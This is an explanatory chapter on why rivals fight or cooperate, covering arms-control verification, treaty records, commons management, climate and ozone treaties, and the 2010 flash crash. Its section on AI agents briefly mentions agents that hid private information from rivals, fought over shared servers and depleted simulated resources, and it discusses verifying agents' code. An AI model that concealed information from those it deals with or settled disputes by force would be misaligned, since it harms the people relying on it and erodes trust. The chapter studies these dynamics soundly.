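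Powell (2006) argued that a dispute over an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for a prize worth 100, with a 0.6 chance for A. On average A would get 60 and B would get 40, without the losses of a war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while it can still expect 25 by fighting. The lottery therefore works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

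None of this predicts particular wars well, because rivals almost always have secrets and reasons to lie, yet most of the time they don't fight. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the gamble over B's costs, for example, A makes the same choice whether B is tough or soft, so only B's hidden costs decide whether war follows. Weapons treaties are easier to compare, because historians can look at what each side could see and what it stood to gain by cheating.

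### What inspectors learn besides the answer

An arms race presents the same puzzle as a war. If two countries each build a hundred missiles, the balance between them may not change, but both have paid for the missiles. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries so seldom agree to avoid this expense, which by their figures came to 2.2% of world output in 2016. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a country can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in.

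One explanation is that inspection close enough to reassure one side can expose the other. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable deal needs monitoring that catches enough cheating to make cheating unattractive, but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

The two requirements can clash. Suppose B gains 30 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if A catches it. To deter cheating, inspectors then have to catch at least 60% of it, because at that rate B's expected gain and loss are both 12. But inspectors also find weak spots in B's defences. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 without inspection and rises by 0.04 for every ten percentage points of detection. At 60% detection, A's chance is 0.84, so a surprise attack is worth 69 to A. A split that gives A between 69 and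 75 can still hold. If A got more than 75, B would do better to throw the inspectors out and fight, which is worth 25 to B.

If the banned weapon is so powerful that B would gain 80 by cheating unnoticed, inspection has to catch 80% of cheating to deter B. At that level, an attack is worth 77 to A, which is more than any split that B would accept. No level of inspection works, because less would let B cheat and more would make B easier to attack.

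Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

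They conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but the evidence can't establish that. A government already encouraging coups might have found another reason to invade. Their explanation of Iraq's behaviour is stronger, because it fits where the obstruction happened, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing the danger.

### The record of five treaties

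The treaties below are among the best known attempts to limit weapons, and they differ widely in what they let each side check.

| Treaty | Terms | Checks | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships: 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | No inspections | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No developing, making or storing of biological weapons | No inspections; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Still in force, despite a huge secret Soviet programme |
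| INF Treaty (1987) | No US or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001; satellites | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No chemical weapons; members destroy existing stocks | A permanent international inspectorate | Still in force; the last declared stocks went in 2023 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each for the US and Russia | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side; data exchanges; satellites | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

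Battleships suited a treaty without inspectors. They took years to build, in yards that spies and reporters could watch, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Spies could fail to notice that a ship was slightly too heavy, but a small excess hardly mattered. The negotiators also traded concessions across issues, as Fearon's theory suggests they could. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return the US and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

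The same countries failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would reveal how low its own stocks were, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar limits succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos.

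Easy monitoring made the Washington treaty possible but did not make it last. Monitoring could not stop the countries from competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, or stop Japan from leaving when its government no longer wanted a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty limits something that outsiders can't see. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and satellite images can't show which it is doing. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Some of the programme's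 scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but it had no way to prove this to the Soviet Union's satisfaction.

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The same inspections can both miss cheating and reveal secrets, as in the example where B gains 80 by cheating.

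The talks on INF missiles nearly failed for a similar reason. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories.

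In the second round, the Americans asked for constant access to only one missile factory. A sensor at its gate could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military secrets. Each side could still have hidden a few missiles, but the inspections were good enough, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

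The INF Treaty ended because of two problems that better monitoring would not have solved, not because of the trade-off between transparency and security. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied while making accusations of its own. American intelligence believed it had found the missile without inspectors, but the United States could not make Russia give it up. Meanwhile China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the same class.

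### Why the chemical weapons treaty did better

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. These were the last of the stocks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, which totaled about 72,000 tonnes from eight countries. This was a great success for a treaty that covers nearly every country. Several things made chemical weapons easier to limit than missiles or germs.

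The owners did not much want the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty. In terms of the numerical example, B had little to gain from cheating, so inspection did not have to catch as much. Watching the destruction also revealed little of military value, because the shells and drums that international inspectors counted were on their way into furnaces or chemical reactors.

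The treaty also allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. Like the sensor at the missile factory, these rules let inspectors answer one question without learning the answers to others. No member had requested such an inspection by the time the last declared stocks were gone, so it is hard to know how well they would work.

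Money and patience mattered too. Western governments helped pay for Russia's destruction plants, and members extended the original 2007 deadline several times instead of treating every delay as a breach.

Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention were good at confirming that declared weapons were gone, but a government determined to keep a small hidden supply could probably do so. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. In 2018 someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stock the year before.

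### What happened to New START

New START was meant to make the United States and Russia familiar with each other's forces. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, and that they had exchanged over 2,300 notifications by the following year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine.

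The limits mostly held even then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials saw no large breach, although they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Satellites and other intelligence were apparently enough for a rough check over a few years without inspectors. The limits may also have held because both countries had planned their forces around them, and changing such plans takes time and money.

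Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The United States never formally answered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one, Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said in a speech quoted by RFE/RL that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the country faced several.

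DiNanno's objection is about a shift in power. China is building up its arsenal and has refused to accept limits while it is so far behind. If the United States stayed at 1,550 warheads, it would be betting on how China will behave once it has caught up, and China can't make a binding promise about that now. But letting the treaty lapse is also risky. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading their existing missiles and bombers to the maximum. It considers this very unlikely but expects each side to plan for the worst.

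In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the American and Russian arsenals.

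Some critics think the whole effort is misguided. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington avoids acting on other countries' breaches to protect the negotiations. It also doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical. The first point fits the Biological Weapons Convention, which carried on much as before after Sverdlovsk. The second goes too far, because in 1922 five rivals limited their battleships, which were then the main measure of naval power.

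### Would capable AI systems fail in the same way?

*Conflict*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Book, lists shifts in power, private information and indivisible prizes as reasons AI agents might fight instead of negotiating. There are already small examples. The three rewriting agents could not split their server, and the Rust agent hid what it knew about its own chances when it helped choose the contest. GPT-5.6 Sol's price agreement failed because nothing bound Sol to it.

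Power could also shift faster between AI agents than between countries. A navy takes years to build, but a company can replace its agent with a stronger model overnight. An agent that expects its rival to get an upgrade next week is in B's position and has a reason to settle matters by force today.

Capable agents might be able to remove these causes of conflict. An agent might be able to show a rival its code or instructions, which would be much stronger evidence than a diplomat's word. In the example where a war costs B either 15 or 35, a B that could prove its costs were 15 would do so and receive 25. If B offered no proof, A would conclude that the costs were 35 and leave B 5. The 30% risk of war would disappear because A would no longer have to gamble. When power is shifting, it would also help if agents could bind themselves to promises more firmly than governments can, which they might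 do with contracts that software enforces.

But some secrets lose their value when an agent proves them. An agent that has found a flaw in a rival's server might want better terms because of it, but if it demonstrates the flaw, the rival can fix it. Japan had the same problem in 1904, because revealing its plan of attack would have let Russia prepare.

A neutral program might get around this by examining both agents' secrets and reporting only the odds, or only whether each is keeping to an agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman suggest something similar for arms control, with a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. They warn that both sides would have to trust the third party to be impartial and safe from infiltration, which the inspectors in Iraq were not. A program may be easier to check than a team of inspectors, but each side would still need to know that its rival was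 running the code it had handed over. Even then, nobody can reliably predict what a large AI model will do by reading its code.

These tools may also be hardest to build when they would matter most. A company racing its rivals could lose its lead by letting them inspect its agent, so it may deploy agents that have no safe way to share information or make binding promises. Better tools would also not help when agents value a rival's loss for its own sake, or when principals would rather have their agents fight.

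## Why do groups ruin what they share, and when do they stop?

Arms treaties usually bind two or a few rivals, but a fishery can have thousands of users, and nearly two hundred governments share the atmosphere. With so many users, each one's restraint mostly helps the others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide things all their members want.

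Suppose a sea wall costs 30 and prevents damage worth 100, spread evenly over the houses behind it. With three houses, each owner saves about 33, so any one of them would build the wall even if the others paid nothing. With ten houses, each saves 10, so nobody will build it alone. They could pay 3 each, but every owner would rather let the other nine pay. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the cost to others.

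The idea is older than Olson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail without him. A thousand people cannot agree to do it, he argued, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson thought that large groups needed either coercion or selective incentives, benefits that only contributors receive. Many trade unions made membership compulsory, for example, and professional associations offered their members cheap insurance. He also noticed that one big member may provide for the whole group. If one of the ten buildings were a hotel that stood to lose 40, its owner would build the wall alone and the neighbours would get it free.

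Three years later the biologist Garrett Hardin published *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herders on a pasture open to all. Like the agents that share an energy reserve, each herder gains by taking more, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is bare. Hardin saw two remedies: divide the commons into private property, or have the users agree to coerce one another. His essay was mainly about population growth, and he wanted to use mutually agreed coercion to limit how many children people had.

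Hardin's herders never talk to each other, and nobody can keep newcomers out. Real English commons usually had rules about who could graze animals there and how many. Hardin later conceded that he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons.

### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Most of those waters were then open to any country's trawlers, much like Hardin's pasture. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles, pushed out most foreign boats and set yearly quotas. The fishery now had the kind of authority Hardin recommended, but it still collapsed 15 years later.

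Canada's policy was to catch about a fifth of the cod each year, which required knowing how many there were. Government scientists estimated the number from their own survey trawls and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The commercial catch rates were misleading because cod gather in dense shoals. If the number of shoals falls from 100 to 50, a crew with good sonar can still find one every day and fill its nets. The scientists therefore overestimated the stock, and quotas meant to limit the catch to a fifth of it allowed perhaps twice that share.

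Fishers in small boats near the shore saw their catches fall during the 1980s. In 1986 their association published a review by three biologists, who argued that the official estimates were too high. By early 1989 the government's own scientists agreed. They calculated that the policy allowed a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's 266,000. The fisheries minister chose 235,000. In 1990 an independent panel also urged deep cuts, but the quota stayed close to 200,000 that year and around 190,000 the next.

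The ministers had reasons for this. A quota of 125,000 tonnes would certainly have closed fish plants immediately in one of Canada's poorest provinces, while the collapse was only a forecast by scientists who had been wrong before. Governments had also encouraged people to buy boats and build plants after 1977, so more families depended on the fish than the stock could support.

In July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, a Newfoundlander, announced a halt to commercial cod fishing that was meant to last two years but continued until 2024. About 30,000 people lost their work.

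Overfishing may not have been the only cause. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's assessment reports that the water turned extremely cold and that capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. It estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose from under a third of the adult cod each year to about 92% at their peak. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone explained the collapse. The question is hard to settle because cod that crews catch and secretly dump can be mistaken for natural deaths. But fishing had killed more cod than natural causes had for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, so the stock had few fish to spare when conditions got worse.

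The cod are now recovering. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat estimates that the spawning stock weighed 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 70% chance that it is in what Canada calls the healthy zone. The 1968 catch alone weighed about 50% more than the entire spawning stock does now.

The northern cod quota is already causing arguments again. In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) says the decision keeps the stock on a path to recovery. FFAW-Unifor, the main fishers' union, had welcomed the stock assessment in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* accuses the government of ignoring scientific warnings, and puts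 the total catch, including foreign and recreational fishing, at more than 65,000 tonnes.

The assessment supports some of this criticism. With a catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, the stock has an estimated 44% chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 36% at the previous year's catch. The chance of it falling back into the critical zone is only 5%. But the scientists warn that they have lowered their estimate of what a healthy stock looks like, which makes the cod's condition seem to improve faster than their numbers. Fishers are also returning fewer of the tags that scientists attach to cod than the larger catches would suggest. This time the scientists set aside the more reassuring data, which implied that fishing was taking a smaller share of the stock.

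### Communities that kept their commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases that Hardin's argument had left out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared failed cases with pastures, forests, canals and fisheries that local people had managed for decades or centuries. She won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents have shared mountain pastures for more than five hundred years. Under a rule from 1517, no family may send more cows up in summer than it can feed through the winter. Its own winter hay sets the limit, so it can't buy extra cows each spring to put on the pasture. Cheating is also hard to hide, because the villagers count the cows at the start of the summer to work out each family's share of the cheese. The official who fines cheats keeps half of the money.

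Another is the inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s their cooperative began to experiment with a rota. Each September the fishers list all the usable spots and draw lots for them. Every day until January each boat moves one spot to the east, and after that the boats move west, so everyone gets a turn at the good places. The rota needs no patrols, because if somebody takes a good spot out of turn, the fisher whose turn it is will find him there.

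From cases like these, Ostrom drew eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. She called them design principles.

| Design principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Outsiders who bought land in Törbel got no grazing rights |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Törbel's limit depends on winter hay |
| Users help to change the rules | Törbel's cattle owners vote on how to run the pastures |
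| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Alanya's fishers guard their own turns |
| Penalties start small and grow | In some Japanese villages, a forest guard might ask an offender for sake, while the worst offenders risked expulsion |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Farmers in Valencia, Spain, take quarrels over water to a court that meets every Thursday |
| The state lets users organise | Turkish law gave cooperatives a say over local fishing |
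| Large systems have several layers | Each canal in Valencia has its own organisation, and the canals settle shared problems jointly |

Later research mostly supports Ostrom's list. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good evidence for the principles, though they split three in two to make them more precise. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo compared 130 fisheries in 2011 and found that strong local leadership, which isn't on the list, was the best predictor of success.

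This evidence doesn't prove that adopting the principles would rescue a failing commons. Researchers chose which cases to study, and existing trust among villagers may make it easier both to agree on monitoring and to look after their pasture. Ostrom considered Alanya fragile, partly because nothing limited the number of fishers who could join the rota.

### What those communities could rely on

The principles depend on conditions that Törbel had and many larger groups lack. One is knowing who the members are, as the villagers did. Without that knowledge, restraint by existing users leaves more for newcomers. Groups of AI agents could easily fail to meet this condition, since an owner can start a hundred new copies in a minute.

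The villagers could also see what everyone took, since cows on a mountain are easy to count. Cod are much harder to count, and Newfoundland's managers misjudged both the stock and the share of it that boats were taking. Many of the AI agents that emptied simulated lakes of fish had exact figures, so good information is not enough if those sharing a resource don't reason about what will happen next.

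Small first penalties matter because people make mistakes and have bad years. Under the GRIM strategy, one breach ends cooperation forever. If ten users each broke a rule by accident in 1% of rounds, at least one of them would slip in almost 10% of rounds, so cooperation would last only about ten rounds on average. A small fine lets the group correct a mistake and carry on. Neighbours are also more willing to report each other when the penalty won't ruin anyone.

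Finally, the users expected to keep dealing with each other. A family in Törbel that cheated would still be living there the next summer, and its children would inherit the same pasture. A trawler that had crossed the Atlantic in 1968 could fish somewhere else.

### Why it is harder between states

Communities like these usually operate under a government. The economist Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that Alanya's cooperative got its authority from national law. Countries have no government above them, so a treaty on a shared resource must enforce itself, as Barrett (1994) had argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Under such a treaty, no member gains by leaving or cheating, and no outsider gains by joining.

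Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A country pays 5 to make a cut, and the cut gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 2. A country that cuts alone loses 3, but if all ten cut, each gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

In Barrett's model, each country first chooses whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then decide together what is best for the group, and every other country decides alone. Outsiders never cut, because each would give up 5 to gain 2. Two signatories wouldn't cut either, since each would get 4 − 5 = −1, but three or more would.

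| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they don't cut) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

If one country leaves a treaty of all ten, the other nine still find it worthwhile to cut, so the country that left gets 18 instead of 15. The next one to leave also gains, and so on until three are left. If one of those three leaves, the other two stop cutting and everyone gets 0, so each of the three prefers to stay and get 1. A fourth country won't join, because its gain would fall from 6 to 3. Only a treaty of three is stable, and under it the ten countries together gain 45, instead of the 150 they would gain if all ten stayed in.

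The other nine could threaten to stop cutting if one country left. That country would stay if it believed them, but carrying out the threat would leave each of the nine worse off by 13, so they would be tempted to forgive the departure and keep cutting. GRIM has the same weakness when players can renegotiate.

Repeating the game doesn't solve this. Suppose a country that cheats must make amends by cutting alone for one round, which gives each of the others 2. In a group of three, going straight back to full cooperation would give each of them only 1, so they prefer to carry out the punishment. In a group of four, it would give each of them 3, so they would rather skip the punishment, and the cheating country knows this.

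The stable number of countries is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country, here 5/2, so three. If a cut cost 19 instead of 5, all ten countries would stay in the treaty, because the other nine would stop cutting if one left. But each would gain only 20 − 19 = 1. Barrett concludes that when a treaty can include everyone, it usually achieves little, and when there is a lot to gain, few countries will stay in. This also makes Olson's claim more precise, because the largest group that can cooperate depends on the problem and can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to two hundred or more.

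In this version of the model, the treaty fails even though its members always keep their promises. This matters because most countries do comply with most of the treaties they sign. International law doesn't require a country to join a treaty, though it may require the country to comply once it has joined.

The model leaves out a lot, including that real countries differ in size and can make partial cuts. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that large coalitions can form when members cooperate only partly. So the number three is much less reliable than the reason behind it, which is that each country would like the treaty to succeed without having to join.

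### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement limit greenhouse gases. Under all three, countries are expected to pay for a benefit that everyone shares.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | All members phase out listed chemicals, poorer ones later | Rich countries cut emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels; poorer ones had no targets | Each country sets its own target |
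| Trade measures | Members may not trade the chemicals with outsiders | None | None |
| Payments | A fund covers poorer members' extra costs | Rich countries could buy credits for cuts made in poorer ones | Rich countries promise money, with no fixed shares |
| Substitutes | Ready for most uses within a few years | Few cheap ones at the time | Cheap for electricity and cars, harder for steel and flights |
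| Leaving | A year's notice, but then the trade limits apply | A year's notice; Canada left in 2012 | A year's notice; the US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Members | 198, including every UN member | 192, without the US and Canada | 194 after the latest American exit |

The Montreal Protocol has by far the best results. Its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The ozone hole over Antarctica still varies with the weather. The UN's weather agency reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades (WMO, 2026). The American government agency NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole seventh largest in 48 years of records, but that hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to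 return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade measures gave countries a reason to join. In Olson's terms, access to members' markets was a selective incentive. The measures also stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling the same chemicals back to members. Payments brought in poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and had other priorities. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to set up the fund. In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

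The Kyoto Protocol penalized countries that missed their targets, but the penalty was easy to escape. A country that fell short had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. Since countries negotiated their own targets for that period, they could ask for easier ones or refuse to take part. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left the treaty. Japan and Russia stayed but took no targets for the second period. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* lists five conferences between 2009 and 2013 that failed to agree on a successor.

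Nearly all the rich countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol until 2012 met their targets, some by buying credits. The collapse of Soviet industry in the early 1990s made the targets easy for Russia and its neighbours. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. Compliance among members was good and most of the growth came from countries without limits, which is close to what Barrett's model predicts.

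The Paris Agreement got countries to join by asking less of them. Countries choose their own targets and report on their progress, and the main pressure comes from publicly shaming those that lag behind, as *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy* explains. Shaming has little effect on a government that rejects the goal, and the United States has now left twice without penalty under the agreement.

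It is hard to say how much Paris has achieved. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with well over 3°C in forecasts from around the time of the agreement. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway as solar panels and batteries became cheaper, though national targets helped create the markets that made them cheap. Global emissions were still rising in 2024.

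### Was ozone just an easier problem?

There is a strong case that it was. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages, including a clear link to skin cancer, agreement among scientists, usable substitutes, and benefits large enough for influential countries to act on their own. An American government estimate from the 1980s found that cutting alone would bring the United States over a trillion dollars in benefits and cost about $21 billion. In the model with ten countries, this is like lowering the cost of a cut from 5 to 1. Each country then gains 1 by cutting, whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma.

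Barrett accepts this for the rich countries, arguing that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty's real task was to bring in the poorer countries and stop production from moving to them, and its design mattered a great deal for that.

Climate change is harder to address than ozone depletion in almost every way. In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made most of the ozone-depleting substances, while nearly every business uses fossil fuels. People today also have to pay for cutting emissions, and many of those who will benefit aren't born yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each generation can leave the costs to the next without becoming worse off itself, so even a perfect agreement among everyone alive today might not protect later generations.

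Trade measures could still help with climate change. Suppose that in the model an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each treaty member, and that the restrictions cost the members nothing. With nine members, an outsider gets 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 by staying out and 15 by joining, so it joins. With only three members, it gets 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it stays out. Joining starts to pay once there are seven members. Treaties of three and ten members are both stable, but it is difficult to get from three to ten. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit creates, at best, a coordination game.

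In practice, trade restrictions also hurt the members that impose them. Banning trade in a few refrigerants costs them little, but restricting trade in everything made with fossil fuels would do real harm, and outsiders might doubt that the members would go through with it. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. The European Union has started something narrower, a carbon border charge that has applied since January 2026 to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. It is too early to know whether the charge will persuade other countries to cut emissions.

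Well-designed agreements have also worked among small numbers of countries. By 1911 hunters from four countries had killed most of the fur seals in the North Pacific, many by shooting them at sea, where they often lost the bodies. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to hunt only on land. The countries that owned the breeding islands gave a share of the skins to those that stopped hunting at sea, and all four refused to import skins from anyone who broke the ban. The herds recovered over the following decades. In slides from *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett credits the treaty with changing the rules of the game.

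The Montreal Protocol's later history may be the best test of the two explanations. Many companies had replaced the old chemicals with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs too, using the same fund and similar trade limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. So the Montreal design has worked on a climate problem. But HFCs share the features that made the ozone problem easy, since they have substitutes and relatively few factories make them.

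A well-designed agreement also needs a way to see what members are doing. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. The air also contains more HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, than countries' reports account for. At the November 2026 meeting, members asked for more analysis of this gap but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

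Even a successful treaty can leave a large gap in its rules. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

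## Can automatic stops contain a fast chain of reactions?

Scientists had years to trace the new CFC-11 emissions, but competing programs can do their damage in minutes, before anybody understands what is happening. A rule that limits this damage therefore has to work without waiting for a person. American stock exchanges adopted such rules, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and financial markets now have the longest record of using them.

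### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. That September, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American stocks and futures, reconstructed what happened next in a joint report, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

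The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That works if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a contract for seconds or minutes. They soon resold the contracts, largely to each other, and every resale added to the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

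This can happen without any program malfunctioning. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the day's trading, concludes that the high-frequency firms behaved as they had on the three previous days. But by 2:45, orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. The rule applies when a price move is about to trigger a run of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). Buyers came in, and when trading resumed the price began to rise.

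The timing suggests that the pause helped, but we can't tell from one event what would have happened without it. The pause covered only futures, and it did not stop the original seller, whose program kept going until 2:51. In the stock market, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had switched off their own programs because prices looked wrong. These private stops protected the firms that used them but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Some shares sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

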